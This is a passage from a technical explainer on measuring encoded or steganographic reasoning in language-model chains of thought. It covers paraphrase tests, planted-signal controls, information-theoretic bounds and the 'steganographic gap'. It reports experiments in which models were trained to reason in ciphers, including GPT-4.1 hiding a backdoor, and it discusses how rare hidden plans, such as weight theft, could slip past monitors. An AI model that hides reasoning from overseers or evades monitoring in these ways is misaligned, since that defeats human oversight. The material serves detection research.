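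With repeated rewording, the model also tends to pick up the paraphraser's style in its next paragraph. The paraphraser then rewords that paragraph too, and the trace drifts further from anything the model would normally write. Roger expected this drift to lower accuracy in a way that would be hard to distinguish from the effect of removing hidden content.

A paraphraser also sometimes changes the meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare 100 original traces with their paraphrases in each of three subjects. It judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of science traces, 93% of mathematics traces and 92% of logic traces. The mathematics and logic traces contained more intricate arguments, and the paraphraser occasionally lost a nuance. If 7% of paraphrases alter the reasoning and a third of those turn a right answer into a wrong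 one, accuracy falls by 2.3 percentage points. With only 100 traces, the true rate of altered mathematics traces could be from about 3% to 14%.

In one example Roger published, the original trace correctly calculates the cosecant of 330° as −2 and then pauses to check the calculation. The paraphrase replaces that pause with a statement that the result is wrong. A model trained on such paraphrases can learn to reject correct results. In another of Roger's examples, the trained model labels its own correct coordinates as wrong.

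In the train-on-paraphrases design, the copy trained on paraphrases may also fail to learn useful habits that were visible in the original text. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's answers and found that paraphrasing the answers first reduced the student's gains in mathematics. According to the paper, paraphrasing probably overwrote some of the teacher's reasoning heuristics. Paraphrases of long solutions were also often much shorter than the originals, which made the loss worse. To limit the shortening, the researchers split each solution into chunks of roughly 1,400 characters and paraphrased each chunk separately.

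Roger controlled for length by discarding traces whose paraphrases were at least 25% shorter or longer than the originals, about a tenth of the total. He also asked for common formatting, because a base model might find an unusual style harder to learn. These precautions reduce the unwanted effects of paraphrasing, but researchers still need to measure the effects that remain.

### Sham edits

A sham edit disturbs the trace in the same way as the paraphrase but keeps the wording that might carry a code. For the tagged blocks, the sham condition would keep the tags and the original text inside them. The researcher compares paraphrased blocks with original blocks on the same problems, using McNemar's test as before. Measuring how much the tags themselves matter takes a third condition, but not more problems.

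Roger suggested first training the model on its own traces, cut into tagged blocks, to make the format familiar. A further version would also paraphrase some of the training blocks so that the model gets used to reworded text, but the model might then learn a paraphrased version of the code.

Tags do not reproduce the harm a paraphrase does by altering meaning. A researcher can measure that harm by applying the real paraphraser to text that contains no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues did this with 2,000 ordinary loan summaries and a model that had never seen any of the planted signals.

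| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Applications to accept | Applications to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Prompt adapted from Roger | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive prompt | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The aggressive prompt lowered overall accuracy by only 3 points, but accuracy rose by 3 points on one kind of application and fell by 8 on the other. The paraphraser often replaced exact figures with vague descriptions or left them out, which weakened the evidence against applicants in financial difficulty. In one case it relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number, which made them twelve times as large.

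For a paraphrase experiment, the closest equivalent is to paraphrase traces from a model that has had no chance to learn a code, such as a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. If harm and help are the same for both sets of traces, subtracting the control gap from the main gap leaves r × E. But the variances of the two gaps add, so at a discordance rate of 10%, detecting a 1-point difference between them takes about 15,700 problems for each comparison, twice as many as detecting a 1-point gap in a single comparison.

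Roger also deleted random words from both original and paraphrased traces before training a smaller base model on them. If the original traces contained a fragile code, the deletions should lower accuracy more with those traces than with the paraphrased ones. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, with no significant difference between the two kinds of trace. Roger considered the result ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

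### Measuring the removal fraction

A planted signal is a positive control, a case in which the researcher knows that the effect exists and checks whether the experiment finds it. The removal fraction for the signal is

r = (accuracy with original − accuracy with paraphrase) / (accuracy with original − accuracy without the signal)

Liu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning in a code, in order to validate their measures. They produced the training traces by giving a model a codebook, an example of reasoning written in the code, and a question. A researcher could run such a model through the same paraphraser and sampling settings as the main experiment.

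Uncertainty in the estimate of r carries over to E. Suppose the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, and r is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. The best estimate of E is 2/0.4 = 5 points, if harm and help cancel out. For a cautious upper limit, the researcher can divide the one-sided 95% upper limit for the gap, 2.8 points, by the one-sided 95% lower limit for r, 0.24. This gives about 12 points, with at least 90% confidence. Ignoring the uncertainty in r would give a limit of about 7 points.

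Testing one planted signal is not enough, because the six that Anwar and colleagues tested had removal fractions (r) from 0 to 1 under the same prompt. Reporting the lowest r along with the average would show how much the conclusion depends on the kind of code a model might use. Repeating the training also matters, because results can vary between seeds. For the third signal, accuracy after the milder paraphrase averaged 84% across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This corresponds to an average r of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

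The planted signal should also be about as strong as the one the experiment is meant to find. Testing with a signal that determines every answer shows whether the paraphraser removes it, but not whether the experiment could detect a 5-point contribution. The researcher could plant a code that the model needs on only 5% of problems and see how often the whole procedure produces a significant gap.

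Using several paraphrasers provides a further check. If there is encoded reasoning and the paraphrasers cause equal harm, the one that removes more hidden content should produce the larger gap. Suppose tests with planted signals give a removal fraction r of 0.2 for a mild paraphraser and 0.8 for an aggressive one, and the measured gaps are 0.8 and 2.0 points. Removing an extra 0.6 of the hidden content widens the gap by 1.2 points, so removing all of it would produce a gap of E = 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points. The remaining 0.4 points of each measured gap are harm.

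The assumption of equal harm will often be wrong. Anwar and colleagues had a model check 600 paraphrases from each prompt, and it found damaged content in 16% of those from the aggressive prompt and 3% of those from the milder one. If the aggressive paraphraser does more harm, this calculation overestimates E, which is at least the safer error when claiming that there is no encoded reasoning.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that a weak paraphraser may miss important points, while a copy of the model under test might cooperate with it to preserve hidden content. Roger found it very hard to get a smaller Claude model to paraphrase long texts at all and used a larger one. He thought it very unlikely that the larger model had recognised and preserved a code.

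Researchers should also record which paraphraser handled each trace. The software that Liu and colleagues used switches to a second provider if the first fails, and then to simple synonym substitution. A removal fraction measured for a capable language model would not apply to traces paraphrased by synonym substitution.

### The critique of paraphrase-then-train tests

Anwar and colleagues argue that the train-on-paraphrases design is a poor test for encoded reasoning whatever the result. If the two copies score alike, the traces may have contained no code, the paraphrase may have left the code intact, or the base model may have failed to learn it from the original traces. If the copy trained on paraphrases scores lower, the paraphrase may have removed a code, but it may also have removed legitimate reasoning steps or made the text harder to imitate.

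This objection is strong against a result reported without controls. It is less convincing as a reason to abandon the design, because a researcher can estimate both the removal fraction and the harm. A null result would then set a limit on E for the kinds of code that the positive controls represent. Anwar and colleagues prefer to compare how much the original trace helps its writer with how much it helps a trusted model that does not know the code. This avoids the need for a perfect paraphraser, but they acknowledge that the comparison can miss a code if the auditor chooses the wrong task or underestimates how much the trace helps its writer. Underestimating how much it helps the trusted model can make an ordinary trace look encoded.

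Roger had already raised several of these concerns. He noted that a paraphrase might change too little, or change the style in a reversible way, and that an unfamiliar style could lower accuracy without any loss of encoded reasoning. He added that encoded reasoning might help a model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and that those methods might then survive in the paraphrases. The copies could score alike even though the original model would have been worse without encoded reasoning. Roger thought high accuracy after paraphrasing would still be informative, because it would mean that the encoded reasoning was no longer necessary.

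On whether the base model could learn the code, Roger's reply was that the copy trained on original traces scored almost as well as the model that wrote them, so it could not have missed much. This reasoning can be turned into a limit. Let q be the share of E that the first copy acquires. Its shortfall relative to the source model is then at least (1 − q)E, provided that nothing else in the fine-tuning raises its accuracy. With harm and help cancelling out, the gap between the copies is q × r × E. Adding the two parts of E gives

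E ≤ shortfall + Δ/r

With a shortfall of 2 points, a gap of 1 point and r = 0.2, E is at most 7 points. The condition about fine-tuning is important, though, because Roger trained the copies only on traces that reached the right answer. This selection could itself raise accuracy and hide part of a shortfall.

Other experiments suggest that an unfamiliar code would be hard to learn from limited data. Roger trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and some medium-sized Anthropic models on text in a code that is very rare on the internet, without giving them translations. After 40 passes through 80,000 short sequences, their decoded answers were mostly gibberish. The models did much better with codes that are common online. *All Code, No Thought*, which Roger co-wrote, tested up to ten models on mathematics problems in each of 28 ciphers and found a similar pattern. Models could often translate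 a cipher accurately but still reasoned poorly in it, and more fine-tuning data improved their reasoning only slowly.

These findings support Anwar and colleagues' point that several thousand transcripts might not be enough to pass on a code. But they also suggest that a model is less likely to develop an unfamiliar code. Roger argues that reinforcement learning has a chicken-and-egg problem, since a model gains nothing by writing in a code it cannot yet read. He also thinks reinforcement learning teaches a model relatively little new information, because a few megabytes of transcripts can pass on much of what a reasoning model has learned. On that view, a copy should be able to learn any code simple enough to arise in training.

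One objection to Roger's experiments is that he chose the codes arbitrarily, whereas reinforcement learning would favour the code that came most naturally to the model. Roger accepted that his results could not rule this out. A natural code should also be easier for the base model to learn, which would make the train-on-paraphrases test more sensitive to it.

To test this directly with a positive control, a researcher would teach a model a code, collect as many transcripts as in the real experiment, train the two copies and see whether the gap appears. Anwar and colleagues measured how well a model that already knew each signal could read it after paraphrasing, but did not train new copies on the original and paraphrased summaries. Their results are evidence about r, but q remains unmeasured. If q were 0.5 and r were 0.2, a 5-point hidden contribution would produce a gap of half a point.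 Detecting that gap would take about 31,400 problems at a discordance rate of 10%, even with no variation between fine-tuning runs.

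## Converting an accuracy gap into bits about the answer

Accuracy measures how often hidden content changes a model's answer from wrong to right. Hidden content also supplies information when it makes a probable answer certain, but this does not change accuracy if the model would have given that answer anyway. Bits measure both kinds of gain. An accuracy gap sets only wide limits on how many bits the hidden content supplied.

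### Mutual information

The entropy of an answer Y is the average number of bits it takes to settle what the answer is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For two options with probabilities of 80% and 20%, it is 0.72 bits. The mutual information between a trace Z and the answer is the average fall in entropy when a reader sees the trace:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

A reader who already has the problem X needs the conditional version, which counts only what the trace adds to the problem:

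I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

For a maths problem, the mutual information between a trace and the answer, given the problem, is zero. The product of 17 and 24 can only be 408, so the problem leaves no uncertainty for a trace to remove. This holds for every trace, plain or coded, including one that raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 90%, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out the answer from the problem alone.

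### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a limited set of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible answer. The entropy for this set is the lowest average loss that any of its members achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

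Usable information is how much this loss falls when the predictors are given an additional text. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. If the public key is known, a message and its encrypted form determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. But a language model can use only the plain message. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though no processing of a text can increase its mutual information with something else. A chain of thought works similarly. Writing 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 adds no information for a reader with unlimited computation, but it makes the answer much easier to find for a reader with limited computation.

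Hidden content also needs a baseline, because most of what a trace contributes is in plain view. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a predictor that sees a baseline and a new input with one that sees the baseline and a blank, so that the new input gets no credit for what the baseline already explains. *REV* (2022) applies the idea to written explanations, using as its baseline an empty explanation that leads to the answer without giving a reason. In a paraphrase experiment, the baseline is the problem together with the paraphrased trace, Z′:

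hidden usable information = H_V(Y | X, Z′) − H_V(Y | X, Z′, Z)

Most experiments show the model one version of the trace at a time, so they can estimate only H_V(Y | X, Z′) − H_V(Y | X, Z). This difference is never larger than the full quantity. It is smaller, and can be negative, if the paraphrase adds useful information that the original lacks, such as a corrected mistake.

### The least information behind a gap

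Published paraphrase experiments mostly report accuracies. To see what these imply about bits, consider an optimal guesser. This idealised reader always picks the answer it considers most probable, and its probabilities are accurate, so answers to which it gives 80% are right 80% of the time. Let p₀ be its accuracy with the paraphrased trace and p₁ its accuracy with the original, which also contains the hidden content.

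Now take the guesses it makes with the hidden content and pair each one with an answer drawn at random from the probabilities it had without that content. These guesses would be right at most p₀ of the time, because no guess can beat the most probable answer. Paired with the real answers, they are right p₁ of the time. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the real pairing and the random one, a measure of how easy it is to tell the two apart. Someone who sees only whether each guess was right has less to go on, so the relative entropy between the two success rates cannot be larger:

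I ≥ d(p₁‖p₀) = p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The bound also holds for accuracies averaged over many problems, because d is convex. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017), which surveys results of this kind, credits Han and Verdú with lower bounds on mutual information based on the error rate.

For a rise from 80% to 82%, the first term is 0.0292 and the second is −0.0274, so the hidden content supplied at least about 0.0019 bits per trace. The table gives the minimum for other rises from 80%.

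| Accuracy with the hidden content | Minimum information per trace |
|---|---|
| 81% | 0.0005 bits |
| 82% | 0.0019 bits |
| 85% | 0.012 bits |
| 90% | 0.053 bits |
| 100% | 0.32 bits |

For small gaps, the minimum is roughly Δ²/(2 ln 2 × p₀(1 − p₀)) bits, so doubling the gap quadruples the minimum. If a paraphrase removes only part of the hidden content, the minimum therefore shrinks by a larger factor than the gap does. Suppose accuracy is 80% with the original traces and 79% with the paraphrased ones, and the removal fraction is 0.2. The measured gap implies at least 0.0004 bits. Full removal would have produced a gap of 5 points, which implies at least 0.010 bits, or 23 times as much. A researcher should therefore correct the gap for the removal fraction before converting it to bits.

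These figures are minimums, and the true amount can be far larger. Suppose every question has two options and the guesser is 80% sure of its choice each time. To raise accuracy to 82%, the hidden content must sometimes reverse a choice the guesser is 80% sure of, which takes at least 0.042 bits per trace, more than 20 times the bound. If the guesser is instead certain on 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the other 40%, weak evidence is enough, and the same rise takes at least 0.0029 bits.

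A real model can even fall below the bound, because its probabilities are not accurate. For example, if the hidden content raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 on 2% of two-option questions and changes nothing else, accuracy rises by 2 points, but the average gain in log-probability is only 0.0012 bits. The conversion from accuracy to bits is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude for a well-calibrated model, but it may not be reliable for other models.

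### The most information a gap allows

The information gained is the uncertainty about the answer given the paraphrased trace minus the uncertainty given the original trace. An upper bound on the information gained therefore requires an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second.

Fano's inequality provides the ceiling. Let e₀ = 1 − p₀ be the error rate with the paraphrased trace, m the number of possible answers, and h(e) the entropy of an event with probability e. In the form that *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) gives, the uncertainty is at most

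h(e₀) + e₀ log₂(m − 1)

Learning whether the guess is right takes at most h(e₀) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, finding the right answer among the other m − 1 takes at most log₂(m − 1) more bits.

The floor comes from the Hellman–Raviv inequality, under which the error rate is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. An error rate of e₁ with the original trace thus means at least 2e₁ bits of uncertainty. With two options this is easy to see on a graph. The entropy curve is 0 when the guesser is certain and 1 bit when it is tossing a coin, and it bulges above the straight line between those points. The line is 2e₁. The inequality holds for more options as well. (Hellman and Raviv published it in 1970, but *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) notes that there is no agreement on who was first, and that some credit Kovalevskij in 1965.)

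Subtracting the floor from the ceiling gives

I ≤ h(e₀) + e₀ log₂(m − 1) − 2e₁

For a rise from 80% to 82% on two-option questions, the upper bound is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits, almost 200 times the lower bound. In the earlier worked example, the model solved 1,200 of 1,500 problems with the original traces and 1,180 with the paraphrased ones. If those questions had two options, the range would be 0.0008 to 0.35 bits.

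The upper bound hardly depends on the gap, so it remains well above zero when the gap is exactly zero:

| Accuracy in both conditions | 2 options | 4 options | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 95% | 0.19 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.79 bits | 5.0 bits |

The table treats both accuracies as known exactly, so a larger benchmark would not lower these figures. With two options, the bound peaks at 80% accuracy. It is zero at 50%, because a guesser still at chance after seeing the hidden content has learned nothing from it. With more options, a guesser at 50% may have learned something, because the hidden content can rule out all but two answers.

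### A gain of 0.32 bits with no gap

A simple case reaches the upper bound. Suppose every question has two options, and the guesser without the hidden content is 80% sure of its choice each time. Its uncertainty is then 0.72 bits per question and its accuracy is 80%.

With the hidden content, the guesser becomes certain of its choice on 60% of questions. On the other 40%, it learns that the question is harder than it looked, and its confidence drops to 50%. Accuracy is still 80% (60% plus half of 40%), but the average uncertainty is now 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 bits. The hidden content supplied 0.32 bits per question even though the accuracy gap is zero.

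If the guesser keeps its original choice when the options are tied, no answers change, so counting changed answers would also miss the hidden content. That content would still help a model that could put more effort into the doubtful questions or decline to answer them.

Something similar happens in real models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) trained four language models for ten passes through a set of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. By the last pass, usable information on the test set was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models became less certain of the correct labels long before they began choosing wrong labels more often.

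### Comparing log-probabilities

The remedy is to compare the probability of the correct answer under the two conditions instead of counting right answers. For problem i, with correct answer yᵢ, the gain from the original wording is

gᵢ = log₂ P(yᵢ | problem, original trace) − log₂ P(yᵢ | problem, paraphrased trace)

The average gain ḡ over n problems estimates the information lost to the paraphrase, in bits per trace. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual gains. If each problem has several traces or paraphrases, the researcher should average the gains within each problem first, as with accuracy.

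In the case with no gap, the gains take three values:

| Share of questions | Probability of correct answer, paraphrased | Probability of correct answer, original | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 bits |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.68 bits |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.32 bits |

The losses on individual questions average 0.32 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.63. By the normal approximation, about 31 questions would be enough to detect this loss with 80% power, but no number of questions would be enough to detect it from the accuracies.

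Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same kind of difference to measure how hard individual test items are. They fine-tune one model on the text and another on a blank input, then take the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. They also alter the text to find which features carry the information. In a data set of offensive posts, for example, 50 words held most of the usable information about the label. A paraphrase experiment applies this method to wording, using the paraphrased trace as the altered text.

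To get bits per token, divide the total gain by the total number of tokens in the reworded parts of the original traces:

R = Σgᵢ / ΣTᵢ

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens for problem i. Averaging the separate ratios gᵢ/Tᵢ would instead give short traces as much weight as long ones. Because both totals vary with the sample of problems, the standard error of R is approximately

(1/T̄) × √(Σ(gᵢ − R × Tᵢ)² / (n(n − 1)))

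where T̄ is the average number of tokens. Suppose 500 traces of 1,000 tokens each show an average gain of 0.05 bits with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.027 bits per trace, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.094. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.00005 bits per token and an upper limit of 0.00009. These are bits about the answer, and the wording could hold many more bits about other things.

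Averages of log-probabilities are sensitive to extreme cases. If the paraphrase lowers the probability of one correct answer from nearly 1 to one in a million, that problem contributes 20 bits and raises the average over 500 problems by 0.04 bits. A researcher can limit this effect by setting a minimum probability before seeing the results. Xu and colleagues prove a general bound on the estimation error, but it is too loose to help here. With 500 problems and no probability below about 1 in 1,000, it allows an error of 2.4 bits at 95% confidence, even without the term that grows with the flexibility of the predictors. The ordinary standard error is more useful if a few problems do not dominate it.

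If the model continues to reason after the paraphrase, the probability of the correct answer is an average over all the continuations it might write, and the researcher has to estimate it from a sample. If none of ten continuations reaches the correct answer, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Even excluding such cases, the logarithm of an estimated proportion is too low on average, by about 0.08 bits with ten continuations and a true probability of 50%. The bias is larger at lower probabilities, so it exaggerates the loss when a paraphrase lowers accuracy. Making the model answer immediately avoids these problems, but then the experiment measures only what the model can use without further reasoning.

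Liu and colleagues tried this type of comparison on models they knew used a code. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 encoded traces for each of three kinds of puzzle. During training, their Paraphrasability score separated these models from a baseline trained on ordinary traces, and a second paraphraser gave similar scores. The signal was clearest at the earlier checkpoints and faded later, most visibly on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid.

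The score is a ratio and tracks the model's original answer, so it cannot be converted to bits about the correct answer. Even averaging the plain difference in log-probability for the original answers gives the relative entropy between the model's answer distributions under the two conditions. Relative entropy is never negative, so a paraphrase that made the model more accurate would still appear to have removed information. Scoring the correct answer instead avoids this problem.

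### When a paraphrase changes the model's calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Rewording the trace can worsen calibration without removing any information about the answer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of two-option questions after either version of the trace. After the original, it gives its choice a probability of 80%, which matches its accuracy. If unfamiliar wording lowers that probability to 60%, the estimated loss is 0.13 bits. If the paraphraser's confident style raises it to 99%, the estimated loss is 0.62 bits, because the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% whenever it is wrong.

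The error can also hide a real loss. If a model is overconfident after its own trace and better calibrated after the paraphrase, it will appear to gain information from the rewording. This apparent gain could offset the information lost when the paraphrase removes a code.

Recalibrating each condition separately removes much of the problem. A standard method, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The researcher chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of problems, once for the original traces and once for the paraphrased ones. In the overconfident case, a T of about 3.3 turns 99% back into 80%, and the apparent loss disappears. Recalibration also comes closer to the definition of usable information, which uses the best predictor in a set rather than a single model with its existing calibration.

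Recalibration cannot help if the new wording makes the reasoning harder for the model to follow. Separating this harm from the effect of removing a code requires a control with ordinary traces. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that removing traces or replacing them with unrelated text may push some models further from their training data than others.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues replace the logarithm with any utility, a function that scores a response against the true answer, partly because log-probabilities from different models are hard to compare. Their generalised usable information is the best average utility that a set of predictors achieves with the problem and the trace, minus the best it achieves with the problem alone. This is the quantity that Xu and colleagues defined if the utility is the log-probability of the correct answer. If the utility is accuracy,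 it is the number of percentage points of accuracy that the trace adds.

They apply this measure to their comparison between the trace's writer, which they call the Receiver, and the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between what the two gain:

steganographic gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain

Dividing this by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is 0 if the trace helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver.

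In the first validation experiment, the same 14-billion-parameter model served as both Receiver and Sentinel. The Receiver saw the plain trace, while the Sentinel saw a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Both had to answer immediately, without further reasoning. CoinFlip is an artificial task in which the model tracks a series of coin flips. The normalised gaps in the table are calculated from the reported gains.

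| Task | Words in cipher | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | 50% | 48.6 points | 38.9 points | 9.7 points | 0.20 |
| CoinFlip | 100% | 48.3 points | 0 points | 48.3 points | 1 |
| GSM8K | 50% | 58.8 points | 34.9 points | 23.9 points | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 100% | 59.2 points | 0 points | 59.2 points | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 26.4 points | 12.0 points | 14.4 points | 0.55 |
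| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 26.3 points | 0 points | 26.3 points | 1 |

With no words in cipher, the gap was within about 1 point of zero on all three tasks. It was −19 points on GSM8K when the Sentinel was a smaller model, because that model did worse without a trace and so had more room to improve with one.

The size of the gap also depends on the question the readers answer. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so Anwar and colleagues had first written out the numbers as words. When they skipped this step, enciphering every word produced a gap of only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, because the Sentinel could work out the answer from the numbers. The gap was 37 points when they then asked whether MMLU-Pro traces contained a planted remark about being evaluated.

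Two further experiments used models that had learned to write in code. In one, models learned through reinforcement learning to reason about coin flips in code words. When the Receiver used four code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 with a Sentinel that had learned none of them and 0.29 with one that had learned two.

In the other, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it hid a backdoor in a program, and tested whether each reader could recover the secret input that activates the backdoor. With GPT-5 as the Sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 0.65 after 5,000 and 1 after 6,000 (calculated from the reported gains). Over the last step, the Receiver's success rate fell from 87% to 24% and the gap in percentage points shrank from 56 to 24, so the rise to 1 is not a sign of more effective hiding. An ordinary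 GPT-4.1 was a much better Sentinel than GPT-5, with a gap of only 9 points after 5,000 examples. Researchers should therefore report both readers' gains along with the normalised gap, and try several Sentinels.

The measure also detected the six signals planted in loan summaries, including the one that neither paraphrasing prompt had weakened, with gaps of 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly an artefact of the summaries' unfamiliar style, which lowered the Sentinel's accuracy to 48%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

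With accuracy as the utility, the steganographic gap is in percentage points and the normalised gap has no unit, so neither is a number of bits per token. The same bounds as before apply when converting them to bits. On CoinFlip, where each question has two possible answers, a gain of 48 points takes the Receiver from near chance to almost perfect accuracy, which is about 1 bit per trace. On GSM8K, a gain of 59 points takes the Receiver from 32% to 91%, which is at least 1.1 bits for an optimal guesser but could be many more, because the answer can be any number.

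Anwar and colleagues note that a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, while a large amount of irrelevant hidden content produces almost none. A watermark that identifies the model's provider, for instance, has no effect on the answer, so it leaves no gap. They also prove that a code can be undetectable to a reader who lacks another piece of information. Suppose a trace hides the answer to a yes-or-no question, but reverses it whenever a certain coin has come up heads. Only a reader who knows how the coin landed can recover the answer from the hidden bit. A test that doesn't tell the reader how the coin landed will miss the code, whether it compares accuracy or log-probabilities of the correct answer.

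## Bounding the bits per token of a hidden channel

A hidden channel's capacity is the most information per token that the wording of a trace could carry. Its rate is the amount per token that a model actually stores there. An accuracy gap alone does not set an upper limit on either, because a model can store many bits that have little or no effect on the tested answers.

### Hidden bits that leave little or no gap

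Some hidden content does not affect the answers on the test. If every 2,000-token trace contained a hidden 200-bit note about the user, the rate would be 0.1 bits per token, but erasing the notes would not change any answers to maths problems. Erasing content that the model will use only after the test would not change them either. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the steganographic gap, can detect hidden content only if it affects behaviour before the test ends.

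A model might also use the channel very rarely. If it used the channel on one problem in 10,000 and always failed that problem without it, even a paraphrase that removed all the hidden information would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 78 million problems at a discordance rate of 10%. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* raises the possibility that a model hides its reasoning only on rare, high-stakes occasions, such as when it tries to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Paraphrasing is more promising against sabotage spread over many tasks, because results could differ between spot checks with and without it.

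A one-bit answer can depend on many hidden bits. For example, to decide whether a list of 1,000 votes contains more yeses than noes, a model that writes down a running count after every vote needs up to 10 binary digits per count, or about 10,000 in all.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that such problems need long reasoning in a simplified model of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In that model, only a fixed amount of information can pass from earlier text into the computation of each new token, so the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of votes. With fewer tokens, some pair of lists with different majorities would supply identical information at every step. The model would write the same reasoning for both and get one of them wrong.

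They proved similar results for two other yes/no problems, including whether a path connects two points in a network. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and performance dropped substantially when the token budget was too small. Some yes/no questions, such as whether the number of yeses is odd or even, take no intermediate reasoning in the same simplified model. The theorem rules out using the size of the answer as a limit on hidden bits, but it doesn't give the number of bits a model would hide, because it counts all reasoning tokens, hidden or not.

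### A bound with one more assumption

An accuracy gap gives a bound on the rate if the researcher also assumes a limit on how much each problem uses the channel. Let B be the largest number of hidden bits that any problem depends on, T the average number of tokens per trace, and U the upper confidence limit for the gap. The accuracy supplied by encoded reasoning is at most U/r, where r is the removal fraction, provided that the paraphrase does at least as much harm as help. If the model solves each dependent problem with the channel and fails it without, the share of dependent problems is also at most U/r. Each of them uses at most B bits, so

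average rate ≤ (U/r) × B/T

The upper limit in the earlier worked example was 2.6 points, so with r = 0.2, up to 13% of problems could depend on the channel. If the traces average 2,000 tokens and B is 10 bits, the average rate is at most 0.13 × 10/2,000, or about 0.0007 bits per token. If B is 100 bits, the rate is at most about 0.007. Ten bits can store one whole number below 1,000, and 100 bits can store ten.

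The table gives the bound for other values, calculated from the formula with the same gap and trace length. The last column is the rate on the dependent problems alone.

| Bits per dependent problem (B) | Average rate, r = 1 | Average rate, r = 0.2 | Average rate, r = 0.05 | Rate on dependent problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000013 | 0.000065 | 0.00026 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.00013 | 0.00065 | 0.0026 | 0.005 |
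| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0065 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

The bound depends far more on B and r than on the precision of the experiment. Testing ten times as many problems, with the same measured gap, would lower the upper limit from 2.6 to 1.7 points and the bound by a third. Increasing B from 10 to 100 raises the bound tenfold, and the paraphrase experiment provides no information about B. The removal fraction r can be measured with planted signals, but there is no bound if r is zero.

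The formula also assumes that the model always solves a dependent problem with the channel and never solves it without. If the model can still guess correctly a quarter of the time, removing the channel loses only 0.75 correct answers per dependent problem on average. Up to 17% of problems could then depend on the channel, and the bound rises by a third. If the model can usually recompute the lost information, the share of dependent problems could be much higher.

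The bound also doesn't cover hidden bits that the model writes but doesn't need to answer correctly. Suppose a model stored 10 bits in every trace, but only 13% of its correct answers depended on them. Its average rate would be 0.005 bits per token, nearly eight times the bound in the example.

### Average rate and rate on affected problems

The average rate can be low even if a few problems use the channel heavily. With B at 100 bits and r at 0.2, the average is at most 0.0065 bits per token, but a dependent problem could have a rate of 0.05. This second rate is B/T, which does not depend on the accuracy gap. A larger experiment can therefore narrow down how many problems might contain hidden reasoning, but not how much each of them contains.

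This matters for monitoring because a monitor usually reads one trace at a time. Suppose a model hides 100 bits of planning in one trace and nothing in the next 999. The average over all 1,000 traces is 0.00005 bits per token, which is a poor estimate of the rate in the trace that contains the plan.

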